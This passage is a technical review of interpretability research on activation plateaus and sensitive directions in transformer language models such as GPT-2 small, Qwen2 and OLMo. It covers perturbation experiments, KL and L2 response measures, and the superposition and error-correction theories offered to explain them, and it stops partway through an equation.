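# Sensitive directions and activation plateaus in transformer residual streams

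## Perturbing a language model's activations: the basic ideas

A transformer language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Along the way it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations. To learn what these vectors encode, researchers often change one partway through the computation and see how the prediction changes. These experiments have found that small changes to an activation the model produced from ordinary text have little effect, but beyond a certain size the effect rises steeply. The region where changes have little effect is called an activation plateau. It extends further in some directions than in others, and a sensitive direction is one in which a smaller change than usual is enough to affect the output.

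*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described both patterns in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. Stefan Heimersheim did that work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and has since co-written most of the follow-up studies, several with participants in short research programmes such as LASR Labs. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

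### The residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

A transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a larger model of the same general design. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this view of the architecture. It is useful here because a researcher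 who overwrites the vector at one layer controls what all later layers receive at that position.

A feature is a variable that the model, on the usual assumption, represents as a direction in this space: whether the text is in French, say, or whether the subject is plural. An activation x is then a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, though they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. Reading off feature j with an inner product gives

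dⱼ·x = fⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

for directions of unit length. The second term is interference, a spurious signal from the other features. It stays small if the overlaps are small and only a few features are active at once, which is the informal argument that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for why sparse features can share dimensions. For GPT-2 small Heimersheim and Mendel had in mind something like 100 active features out of 20,000. Not all overlap need be an accident of crowding, however. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from the kind that arises because features are related in the data.

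Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers mainly guess at them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on stored activations. Its encoder computes a long list of non-negative strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation x as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of learned directions. Each strength, together with its direction, is called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents. These goals conflict, so the rebuilt vector x̂ always misses part of x.

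To test whether the SAE's reconstruction error matters, researchers replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and run the remaining layers. If the SAE has captured everything those layers use, the model's prediction should barely change. This replacement perturbs the activation by x̂ − x, so the SAE determines both the size and direction of the perturbation. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what other perturbations of that size would do.

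### One experiment from start to finish

Heimersheim and Mendel run GPT-2 small on ten tokens of web text and record the residual stream at the last position, just after the first layer. This vector is the base activation, a. They then pick a target, either the activation from an unrelated text at the same position and layer or a random synthetic vector (drawing one fairly is hard), and subtract a from it to get a direction d. They add a small multiple of d to a, write the result back into the model, run the other eleven layers, and compare the output with the original. Repeating this with larger multiples gives a curve of output change against perturbation size.

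Writing the perturbed activation back into the model is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe its more common use, in which the replacement activation comes from a run on a different input. In a perturbation scan, most replacements don't correspond to any text. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, a change at the last position leaves all earlier positions unchanged, and its entire effect passes through the later layers at that position.

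There are two common ways to move. The simpler one follows a straight line, a + s·u, where u is a vector of length one and s is the distance. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, took 100 steps of 0.5, ending 50 units from the base; a typical activation at that layer has length 56. The other way rotates the activation and keeps its length fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write it as

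a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. The angle θ is the size of the perturbation, and d only decides which way round the sphere the vector travels.

Angles convert to distances by simple geometry. With r = ‖a‖, the displacement has a component r(1 − cos θ) back along a and a component r sin θ across it. The squares add up to 2r²(1 − cos θ), so

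distance = 2r sin(θ/2).

For r = 56, a 10° rotation moves the activation 9.8 units and a 40° rotation moves it 38 units. Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two activations at about 50 units, which corresponds to a rotation of 53°.

The choice matters because a straight step changes both the length and the direction of the activation. Starting from length 56, a straight step of 50 at right angles to a lengthens the vector to 75 and turns it by 42°, while a rotation that ends the same distance from a turns it by 53°. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so length and direction affect later computation differently. Moving straight from one activation toward another shortens the vector instead, because the line between them passes inside the sphere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of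 LLMs*, accept this on the grounds that most such lines stay close to the sphere in so many dimensions. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, prefer to interpolate direction and length separately, which keeps the vectors from becoming unusually short.

The response, too, has more than one definition. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original next-token probabilities p with the perturbed ones q:

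KL(p‖q) = Σᵧ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q takes probability away from tokens that p favoured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists it among the standard patching metrics, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) uses it for sensitive directions. L2 distance is the length of the difference between the original and perturbed residual stream vectors at a late layer. It registers every change between them, including changes that barely affect the prediction. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between those two vectors, so it ignores changes in length.

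Some papers rescale the L2 curve to make prompts comparable. Janiak and colleagues divide the curve by the distance at the end of the interpolation. Shinkle and Heimersheim divide the distance from the first endpoint's output by the sum of the distances from both endpoints' outputs, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

### What happens when the perturbation is very small

For small perturbations there is a formula for the KL response. Let λ be the final vector that the unembedding receives, and let wᵧ be the unembedding's row for token y. The softmax gives log p(y) = wᵧ·λ − Z(λ), where Z(λ) = log Σᵧ exp(wᵧ·λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. If a perturbation shifts λ by Δ, putting this into the definition of KL gives

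KL = Z(λ + Δ) − Z(λ) − w̄·Δ

where w̄ is the average row, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. That average is also the gradient of Z. The right-hand side is therefore the gap between Z and its own tangent, which has neither a constant term nor a linear one. The first term to survive is ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the second derivative of Z, or equivalently the covariance of the unembedding rows under p:

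H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The experimenter perturbs an earlier layer, though. Write δ for the change made there and J for the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix of rates at which each entry of λ responds to each entry of the perturbed activation. To first order Δ = Jδ, and so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀAδ, with A = JᵀHJ.

J maps the perturbation to the top of the network, and H converts the result into a change of probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero and the same shift in λ produces very little KL. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the formula this way in *FishBack*, and *Prompt Geometry* (2026) calls the construction standard. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) add in *Jacobian Scopes* that A is the exact second derivative of the KL. The curvature of the later layers doesn't contribute at second order because it is multiplied by the slope of the KL,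 which is zero at zero perturbation.

The approximation works in practice. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared its predictions with measured KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across eleven models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With no fitted scale, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

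A is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that contribute separately to the response. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ produces a KL of ½μs². Reaching a fixed KL of K therefore takes a step of length s = √(2K/μ), so a direction with a hundred times the eigenvalue reaches K in a tenth of the distance. A small push along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero hardly changes the prediction, either because the later layers shrink the push or because what reaches the output does not shift the probabilities. For any other direction, a weighted average of the eigenvalues takes the place of μ. The mean of this value over all directions in d dimensions is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by d.

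In real models the eigenvalues are very unequal. Wang and colleagues computed A exactly for GPT-2 small and found that the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. They also report an effective rank, which would be 768 if all eigenvalues were equal and 1 if a single one dominated. Its median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. Sensitive directions must therefore exist in a weak sense, and no theory of features is needed to explain why some directions matter more than others. However, A has at most 768 eigenvectors, far fewer than the number of features that superposition is supposed to allow.

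Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula's higher-order terms are guaranteed to stay small. This radius shrinks as the smallest relevant eigenvalue shrinks, and in their tests on a synthetic model, typical steps exceeded it by factors of 82 to 1,183. The formula may well hold some way beyond the radius, but plateau experiments rotate activations by tens of degrees, where it may fail. A describes how the curve first rises from zero, but does not predict where the rise becomes steep.

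### Why a flat start proves little, and what a plateau looks like

KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the KL curve has a minimum at zero perturbation. A smooth curve has no slope at its minimum, so the KL curve of every smooth model starts flat, whether or not the model has been trained or has a mechanism for suppressing small errors, as some theories of superposition require.

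The softmax can even produce something like a threshold by itself. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, with logits that change in exact proportion to the perturbation. The first token starts with a logit lead of 6, which gives it a probability of 99.75%, and a perturbation of size t cuts that lead by t. The KL is 0.04 at t = 3, 0.68 at t = 6 and 3.02 at t = 9, so the curve is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. Giglemiani and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-2 small, where the KL curve looked like a step even when they applied linear perturbations right before the unembedding.

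They chose L2 distance as their main measure for this reason. For small δ, the L2 response is the length of J′δ, where J′ is the Jacobian up to the layer of measurement, so it grows linearly from zero. (Cosine distance starts flat, as KL does.) A plateau in an L2 plot is therefore a shallow ramp, notable because the curve becomes much steeper later. Even then, the ramp has to be compared with something, such as the curve from a different starting point or in a different direction.

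An idealised plateau curve plots the L2 response, scaled to end at 1, against the fraction of the path travelled from one real activation (the base) to another (the target). Suppose the response rises to 0.05 over the first third of the path, climbs to 0.95 over the middle third, and levels off over the last third. The first third is the plateau around the base activation, and the last third is the plateau around the target. The steep rise between them is the plateau boundary, which Giglemiani and colleagues call the blowup.

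Researchers reduce the curve to one number in different ways to measure how far a plateau extends. Heimersheim and Mendel record where KL passes 0.5. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation at which the L2 response passes a threshold. When they compare two directions, they set this threshold at half the lower of the two peak responses. Giglemiani and colleagues mostly use the step with the steepest slope, but they also tried the first step at which the slope differs from its initial value by more than 10%.

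These criteria can give different answers about which directions are sensitive. In Giglemiani and colleagues' data, the steepest rise came earlier on average for perturbations toward activations assembled from SAE latents of matched sparsity (step 49.6) than for perturbations toward random activations (step 52.5). But the departure from a straight line came later for the SAE-based activations, at step 32.9 against 29.8. They attribute this to a steeper initial slope, which can change more before the change counts as a departure.

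## Theory: why a network would ignore small perturbations

The best-developed reason to expect plateaus comes from superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) starts from the interference between overlapping features, which makes a layer's readings of them slightly wrong. Each layer passes these errors on and adds its own, so over many layers they could obscure the features. A deep network that computes in superposition therefore needs some way to remove small errors while keeping the real features. It would also remove an experimenter's small perturbations, because they look the same as interference. Heimersheim and Mendel present the first plateau experiments in GPT-2 small as a test of this argument. Jake Mendel, who advised on those experiments, is also the second author of the superposition paper.

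The size of the errors depends on how crowded the space is. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the spurious part of a reading at about √(s/d) when s features of strength 1 are active in d dimensions and all feature directions are random. With the guess of 100 active features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, that is 0.36. Interference would then lift roughly 1,650 of the 19,900 inactive features above one half, the natural cutoff between off and on. A network with these numbers could not identify its active features just by applying a cutoff to each inner product. If GPT-2 small does identify them this way, they must be fewer, less equal in strength or better arranged than assumed here.

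### How a layer can remove interference

Hänni and colleagues treat features as binary variables. There are m of them, and at most s are on for any input. A feature k counts as represented with error ε if some read-off vector rₖ satisfies

|rₖ·a − fₖ| < ε

for every activation a, where fₖ is 0 or 1. This asks for more than a flat surface that separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases. If cases of both kinds lie arbitrarily close to that surface, the output of the next layer would have to jump between neighbouring points, and no layer has an infinite slope. The paper gives an example of two separable features whose AND (true only if both are on) no single layer can make separable.

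The paper's basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features in one layer. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair. That neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 only when both features are on. With m features, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

Another solution uses fewer neurons by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, with a probability of log²m/√d for each connection. A neuron becomes active when at least two of its features are on, and averaging over all neurons connected to both members of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Other active features sometimes switch these neurons on too, but because few features are active at once, the error is of order log⁴m/√d for a fixed s. Up to powers of log m, an error of ε therefore requires about 1/ε² neurons, or √m/ε² if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

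The trouble comes when one such layer feeds another. Each takes in the errors of the one before, and the total can grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.01 that doubled at every layer would pass one half after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer between computing layers. It works in three steps:

1. Each feature gets a new code, which is a random set of about √(d/s) of the d neurons with a random sign for each.
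2. The layer reads every feature from the incoming activation, multiplies the feature's code by the reading, and adds up the results at each neuron.
3. The layer rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. It does this with a staircase function built from ReLUs, which is flat within 1/3 of each whole number and steep in between.

Without errors, the totals would be whole numbers, since each active feature contributes 1, −1 or 0. Each neuron belongs to the codes of about m/√(sd) features. Their reading errors enter the total with random signs and partly cancel, so errors of size ε add up to about ε·√(m/√(sd)). As long as this combined error stays below 1/3, the rounding removes it completely. The only interference left in the output is new, and it arises because the new codes share a few neurons.

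Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem gives these bounds:

tolerated input error: ε_in < d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4))

output error: ε_out ≈ √(s/d)

The output error does not depend on the input error, so errors cannot build up. The layer is useful only if it tolerates more error than it produces, which requires m < (d/s)^(3/2). When few features are active, a layer of width d can therefore clean up about d^1.5 features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L, which alternates computing and correcting layers, can emulate any sparse circuit with m gates per layer and depth L, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The depth L can be any polynomial in m.

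These results hold for very large networks, and it is not clear that GPT-2 small is large enough. The proof assumes that s is below d^(1/3), which at 768 dimensions allows 9 active features rather than 100. Li and colleagues derive sharper requirements for computing every pairwise AND correctly with a single threshold layer. For 100 active features out of 20,000, the least demanding of their formulas requires more than 10,000 dimensions. A language model doesn't need every pair, so GPT-2 small could still have error correction, but the theory doesn't predict it at that size.

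The theorem also shows only that correction is sufficient, so Hänni and colleagues do not rule out deep networks that keep interference small by other means. Adler and Shavit prove lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), but these are bounds on how large a network must be to compute a given set of features.

Another gap is that the proofs cover only plain stacks of fully connected layers. In a transformer, the residual stream carries a perturbation past every block unless some block writes a vector that cancels it. Even if no block's output changed, the L2 response at a late layer would still rise gently from zero as the perturbation grew.

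### From thresholds to plateaus and sensitive directions

In the correction layer, a perturbation that moves every total by less than 1/3 from a whole number has no effect, while a slightly larger one can change the output abruptly. This works only if the totals start close to whole numbers. If they were spread evenly, a third of them would sit on the steep parts of the staircase, where the layer triples any small change. This leads to Heimersheim and Mendel's first prediction, that there should be plateaus around activations the model produced from text, but not around synthetic vectors that don't correspond to a clean set of features.

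They also predict that a smaller perturbation should be enough to change the output along a feature direction than along a random one, because the whole perturbation goes into one feature's reading instead of being spread thinly over thousands.

An example with illustrative round numbers, not measurements, shows how big the difference could be. Suppose a space of 768 dimensions holds 20,000 inactive features whose directions are random unit vectors, and each feature has no effect on the network until its reading reaches 2. A perturbation along one feature direction raises that feature's reading by 1 per unit of distance, so the reading reaches the threshold when the perturbation has size 2.

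For a random direction, the inner products with the feature directions average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. A feature one standard deviation above the average would reach the threshold only at size 55. But a single crossing is enough to have an effect, so the size needed depends on the largest of the 20,000 inner products. The largest of m normally distributed values lies near √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which is 4.45 here. The largest inner product is therefore about 0.16, which puts the first crossing near size 12. This approximation is somewhat high for this m, and the finite-size formula that Li and colleagues use gives 3.89 standard deviations and a crossing near size 14. By either estimate, the random perturbation has to be six or seven times as large as the pure one, whatever the threshold.

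By the same arithmetic, the plateau boundary should be narrow. In a random direction, about one feature has crossed its threshold when the perturbation reaches size 14, five at size 16, and more than fifty at size 20.

A perturbation spread across several features must be larger to trigger a response. In an equal mixture of two perpendicular features, each receives 0.71 of the perturbation's length, so both cross the threshold at length 2.8 instead of 2. With k such features, they cross at length 2√k, which is larger than a random direction requires once k exceeds 40 or 50.

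Heimersheim and Mendel tested their second prediction using directions toward other real activations in place of feature directions, reasoning that such a direction concentrates the change in relatively few features. But if each activation has 100 equally strong features and the two share none, the difference between them involves 200 features, and each gets only 0.07 per unit. Overlaps among the 200 raise some of the readings, but the first crossing still comes at about 12, hardly earlier than in a random direction. The prediction would hold clearly in this example only if a few features were much stronger than the rest.

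Mixing carries a penalty under thresholds but not under the quadratic formula for very small perturbations. If two eigenvectors of that formula's matrix each reach a given response at size 2, every mixture of them also reaches it at size 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that no quadratic response could make all features more sensitive than all other directions. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixtures of the most sensitive features are more sensitive than the least sensitive features, and if the eigenvalues are all equal, every direction is equally sensitive. If error correction protects features, mixtures should therefore produce a smaller response than pure directions of the same size, and the researchers tested for this in their experiments.

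Both predictions apply only to features that later layers use. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A researcher can therefore find a direction that accurately encodes a concept but see no special effect from perturbing it if later layers don't use it.

### Interference in small networks

Hänni and colleagues designed their correction layer by hand. Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of that paper, later asked what a network would learn if trained to do the same job. In *A tale of three theories*, Vaintrob (2026) trains a network to remove Gaussian noise from vectors in which two or three entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Each of the d entries stands for a feature, but the network's hidden layer has fewer than d neurons. Since almost every entry should be 0, an ordinary squared-error loss would reward a network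 that always outputs zero, so Vaintrob reweights the loss to discourage this.

Each hidden neuron applies the function tanh³, which nearly eliminates small inputs but lets larger ones through. For example, it turns an input of 0.1 into 0.001 and an input of 1.5 into 0.74.

With 1,024 neurons and 3,072 features, the trained input weights cluster around zero or a magnitude of 1.5, and the pattern of which neurons respond to which features looks random. Training therefore produced something close to the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues. When the hidden layer was wider than the input, the weights instead took five values in a regular arrangement. Vaintrob explains the disorder as frustration, a physics term for constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once. The network would do best if all features had perpendicular directions, but there are more features than dimensions.

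This is evidence that training can find such codes, but weaker evidence that training produces plateaus, because tanh³ is flat at zero whatever the network learns. Vaintrob chose tanh³ to make the mathematics tractable. With a softmax loss and GELU, a standard activation function, the weights settled into a different arrangement, with some of them correlated.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim check their method on a simplified network with known features. They draw the weights at random instead of training them, and fit only two numbers, a gain on the input and a scale on the output. The network has 1,024 neurons and four, eight or sixteen times as many features. They perturb an input with two active features and record the perturbation size at which the response passes a threshold. With 8,192 features, this size is 4.1 to 4.3 along two inactive features and 5.9 in random directions.

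That ratio of 1.4 is far below the six or seven of the worked example, probably because the toy network's thresholds belong to neurons rather than features. The example gives every feature its own threshold, which isn't possible with fewer neurons than features. In the toy network, each neuron reads about a tenth of all features. Before the gain, a step of size 1 along a feature changes about 100 neurons by 1 each. A random step of the same size changes all 1,024 neurons by about 0.32, so the random step is much less spread out than it would be over 20,000 separate features. If real networks also have their thresholds in neurons, a small gap between feature directions and random ones would not be surprising.

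Interference affects weights as well as activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) multiply out the matrices between two sets of features to get "virtual weights", the direct effect of each feature on each other feature. Some of these reflect what the network has learned, while others exist only because feature directions overlap. One of their toy networks has to reconstruct 100 features after passing them through 20 dimensions. They removed virtual weights one at a time to see which helped the reconstruction, and trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other.

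A follow-up from the same Anthropic series, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, finds interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the model only slightly worse because other paths through the network push that score down. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

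So a trained transformer contains interference and can tolerate some of it without rounding, because stronger signals outweigh it. Studying one layer is a weak test of Hänni and colleagues' argument, though, because the errors they describe become dangerous only when they grow over many layers.

### Other explanations for flat regions

Lawrence Chan, the last author of the superposition paper, doubted that plateaus supported its theory. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, Chan argued that the results should hold, with or without superposition, for any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information along particular directions. If the same exam question follows different sets of worked examples, the activations will be similar but not identical, and the right answer will be the same, so the output of a model that performs well can't vary much. Training doesn't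 require the same stability around vectors unlike any the model has produced. Sensitive directions would follow because a random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to the directions the model reads, so moving along it changes those readings very little.

Heimersheim accepted that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present. But he argued that correct behaviour is a reason to expect stability and does not explain how the layers achieve it, because some mechanism still has to shrink the perturbation. He granted that this need not be the mechanism in the superposition theory, and that ReLUs that stay at zero until their input is large enough might be sufficient.

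The two accounts differ over when plateaus should occur. If plateaus result from learned robustness, they should also appear in a network with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, and they should be widest where many similar inputs require the same output. If plateaus exist to remove interference, they should weaken as the network gets wide enough not to need superposition. Robustness alone also doesn't explain why a perturbation along a mixture of features would need to be larger than one along a pure feature direction to change the output.

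Another possibility, raised by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, is that real activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that later layers move nearby points back onto it. Most random perturbations would then fade because they point away from the surface. The sensitive directions would run along it. Because the surface curves, these directions would change from one base activation to another, whereas in the superposition account a feature has the same direction everywhere.

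The start of the response curve could also distinguish these accounts. A small step along the surface leads to another activation that the model might have produced, so the output should start to change immediately. If the network is rounding, the curve should start flat even along a feature direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes an intermediate account, in which successive layers draw perturbed activations back into separate basins. Under that account, the curve could start flat in any direction.

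The plateaus could also come from the measurement, since the softmax alone can make a KL curve look like a step. If the softmax fully explained them, the plateaus should disappear when researchers measure L2 distance before the unembedding, and should remain when they perturb the last layer instead of an early one. Heimersheim told Chan that when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between random directions and directions toward real activations disappeared. This suggests that the earlier difference arose in the layers between, not in the conversion to probabilities. It doesn't show how much of the curve's flat start comes from the softmax.

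Normalisation is a less likely explanation. Adding a perpendicular perturbation of size t to a vector of length r turns the rescaled vector that the next block receives by an angle of arctan(t/r). This angle grows fastest at the start and levels off later, whereas an activation plateau is flat at the start. Rescaling can still weaken a perturbation if the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, because a change of fixed size becomes smaller relative to the stream. But this lowers the whole curve without creating a threshold, and it should do so around synthetic activations as much as around real ones of the same length.

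## Perturbation scans: flat regions and sharp thresholds

The most direct test of whether plateaus form around real activations but not synthetic ones is to move away from an activation of each kind and see how far away the output starts to change.

### Moving outward from one activation

Heimersheim and Mendel ran this test on GPT-2 small, using their usual ten-token prompts and perturbing activations after the first layer. They drew the synthetic base activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. These covariance-matched random activations have roughly the same length as real ones and vary most along the same axes, but they don't represent any text.

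They rotated each base activation toward a series of random targets, drawn in the same way, and continued to 180°, where the vector points in the opposite direction. At each angle they measured the KL divergence from that base activation's original output.

The KL divergence hardly changed around real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but it rose immediately around synthetic ones. A 40° rotation is large, about three quarters of the usual distance between activations from unrelated texts. Heimersheim and Mendel report the same contrast for L2 distance and cosine similarity in a late layer. However, the 40° figure comes from reading plotted curves, without an average or a spread, and it applies to one early layer of one small model.

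Heimersheim presented the work as an interim report and asked readers to point out mistakes and trivial explanations. He wrote that the plateau result might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", on vectors unlike those it processes in ordinary use, and that the agreement with the theory was a coincidence. (He later lost confidence in the report's other result, on sensitive directions, but did not withdraw this one.) The off-distribution explanation is hard to rule out because a synthetic vector can differ from a real one in many ways besides lacking a clean set of active features. The covariance measures only how pairs of coordinates vary together, so two collections of vectors can share it even if one forms tight clusters and the other a smooth cloud.

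Small perturbations barely raise KL divergence when the original prediction is nearly certain. If GPT-2 small's predictions were nearly certain for real activations and uncertain for synthetic ones, the KL curves would differ even if the perturbations shifted the final vector by the same amount.

### What changes with L2 distance

Giglemiani and colleagues, a LASR Labs team that included Heimersheim, also found step-like KL curves when they perturbed activations just before the unembedding, where no later layer could correct the change. They suspected that the steps came from the logarithm in KL divergence or from the softmax. A flat KL curve after an early perturbation may therefore reflect suppression by later layers, the top token's large lead at the output, or both.

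Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure something close to this lead in *How Stable is the Next Token*. Their Token Constraint Bound is the largest change in a model's internal state that leaves its dominant prediction roughly intact. The bound depends on the geometry of the output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each token, so a prediction could have a high bound even if the earlier layers do no error correction.

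The L2 distance after the last layer first grows linearly with the size of the perturbation, at a slope that varies from case to case, and then grows faster. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real activation toward another, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for an average of 24 steps, or 12 units. The steepest rise came at step 41, or about 21 units.

Measuring in KL divergence rather than L2 distance flattens the curve before the boundary and also moves the boundary further out. For perturbations toward random targets, the steepest rise came at step 59 on average in KL divergence and at step 52 in L2 distance.

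The team repeated the comparison of base activations using L2 distance. They ran 1,000 perturbations from each kind of base toward random targets and recorded the step at which the distance passed 20. Real activations tended to reach this distance later than both covariance-matched random activations and synthetic vectors assembled from SAE latents. So KL divergence did not create the contrast between real and synthetic activations, although it did create the impression that the output doesn't respond at all at first.

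The distance at which a curve reaches a fixed level of 20 doesn't distinguish a slow start from a response that is weaker throughout. A curve with half the slope everywhere would reach 20 at twice the distance without bending. Individual curves do show the bend, but they vary a good deal, and Giglemiani and colleagues warn that their method for locating the steepest point assumes smoother curves than real ones may be.

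### Moving from one real activation to another

Any comparison with synthetic vectors is open to the objection that the vectors themselves are flawed. Janiak and colleagues avoided synthetic vectors by moving between two activations that both came from text. Their team of six includes all five authors from the previous paper, so it is not independent.

Let A and B be the activations after the first layer at the last tokens of two prompts. Let F(X) be the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position, when the model runs on the first prompt with X in place of A. At a fraction α of the way from A to B, the response is

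d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖

Janiak and colleagues computed this at 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1 and plotted d(α)/d(1). If the later layers acted as a linear map, the plot would be a straight line with a slope of 1. Every curve goes from 0 to 1, so its steepest slope is at least 1. A steepest slope of 10 means the response climbs ten times as fast at that point as it does on average.

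Moving in a straight line between two activations adds a little steepness near the midpoint, because the vector is shortest there and its direction turns fastest. For two activations of equal length at right angles, the direction turns 4/π, or about 1.27, times as fast at the midpoint as it does on average. This effect can't account for slopes that are much steeper than that.

The researchers began with six hand-picked pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The prompts in each pair differed only in their last token. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and its partner ended in "in" instead of "very". The model's top prediction was "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". For the three pairs that the researchers considered dissimilar, including this one, the curve was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between. For the three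 pairs they considered similar, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to straight.

Janiak and colleagues interpret these shapes as evidence of stable regions, their name for activation plateaus. On this reading, dissimilar prompts lie in different regions with a boundary between them, while similar prompts share a region. They also found that, for the dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the top two predictions followed much the same course as the L2 distance, so the jump affects what the model predicts.

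The straight curves are weaker evidence for plateaus than the jumps are. Any smooth function is nearly linear between two points that are close enough, and dividing by d(1) hides how much the output changed in total. One would expect a straight curve both from two activations on the same plateau and from two neighbouring activations in a network without plateaus.

In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues scanned 1,000 paths between real activations, with the step size scaled to the length of each path. The steepest rise came 52% of the way along on average, and usually between 30% and 70%. They suggest that the network treats the contribution of either the base or the target activation as noise when it makes up less than about 30% of the mixture. The later layers would also produce a boundary near the middle if they pulled each point toward whichever endpoint is closer.

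### Larger models and longer training

To go beyond hand-picked examples, Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books through two sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three sizes of Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). In both families, larger models had sharper median curves. Janiak and colleagues also found the steepest slope for each pair separately, and the median of these slopes also increased with model size. Because each pair has its own steepest slope, this median doesn't depend on whether the jumps come at the same place on different paths.

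The hand-picked prompts share every token but the last, so at the far end of the path, writing B into the first prompt reproduces the second prompt's run exactly. With unrelated extracts, the later layers receive B at the last position but still attend to the first prompt's earlier positions. Although B is a real activation, no single text would have produced that combination.

Models of different sizes can also differ in depth. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, so a perturbation after the first layer passes through about twice as many layers in the larger model. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain any difference between them, but they differ in width and many other respects.

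The trend with size fits poorly with the simplest form of the interference account, which predicts weaker plateaus in wider networks. It doesn't refute the account, because a larger model may also represent more features and pack them just as tightly.

Janiak and colleagues used OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training as a control. With random initial weights, the curves were close to straight. They grew sharper as the number of training tokens increased, and this levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. An untrained OLMo has the same normalisation, attention and nonlinear functions as a trained one, and the researchers moved along the same kind of straight path in both, so none of these is enough to create a sharp boundary without training. The control can't show which part of training matters, because general robustness and error correction would both develop as the model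 learns.

A set of curves can become sharper because existing boundaries get narrower or because new ones appear. To see which was happening, Janiak and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space in OLMo-7B. Each slice passes through three real activations, A, B and C, and consists of the points

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

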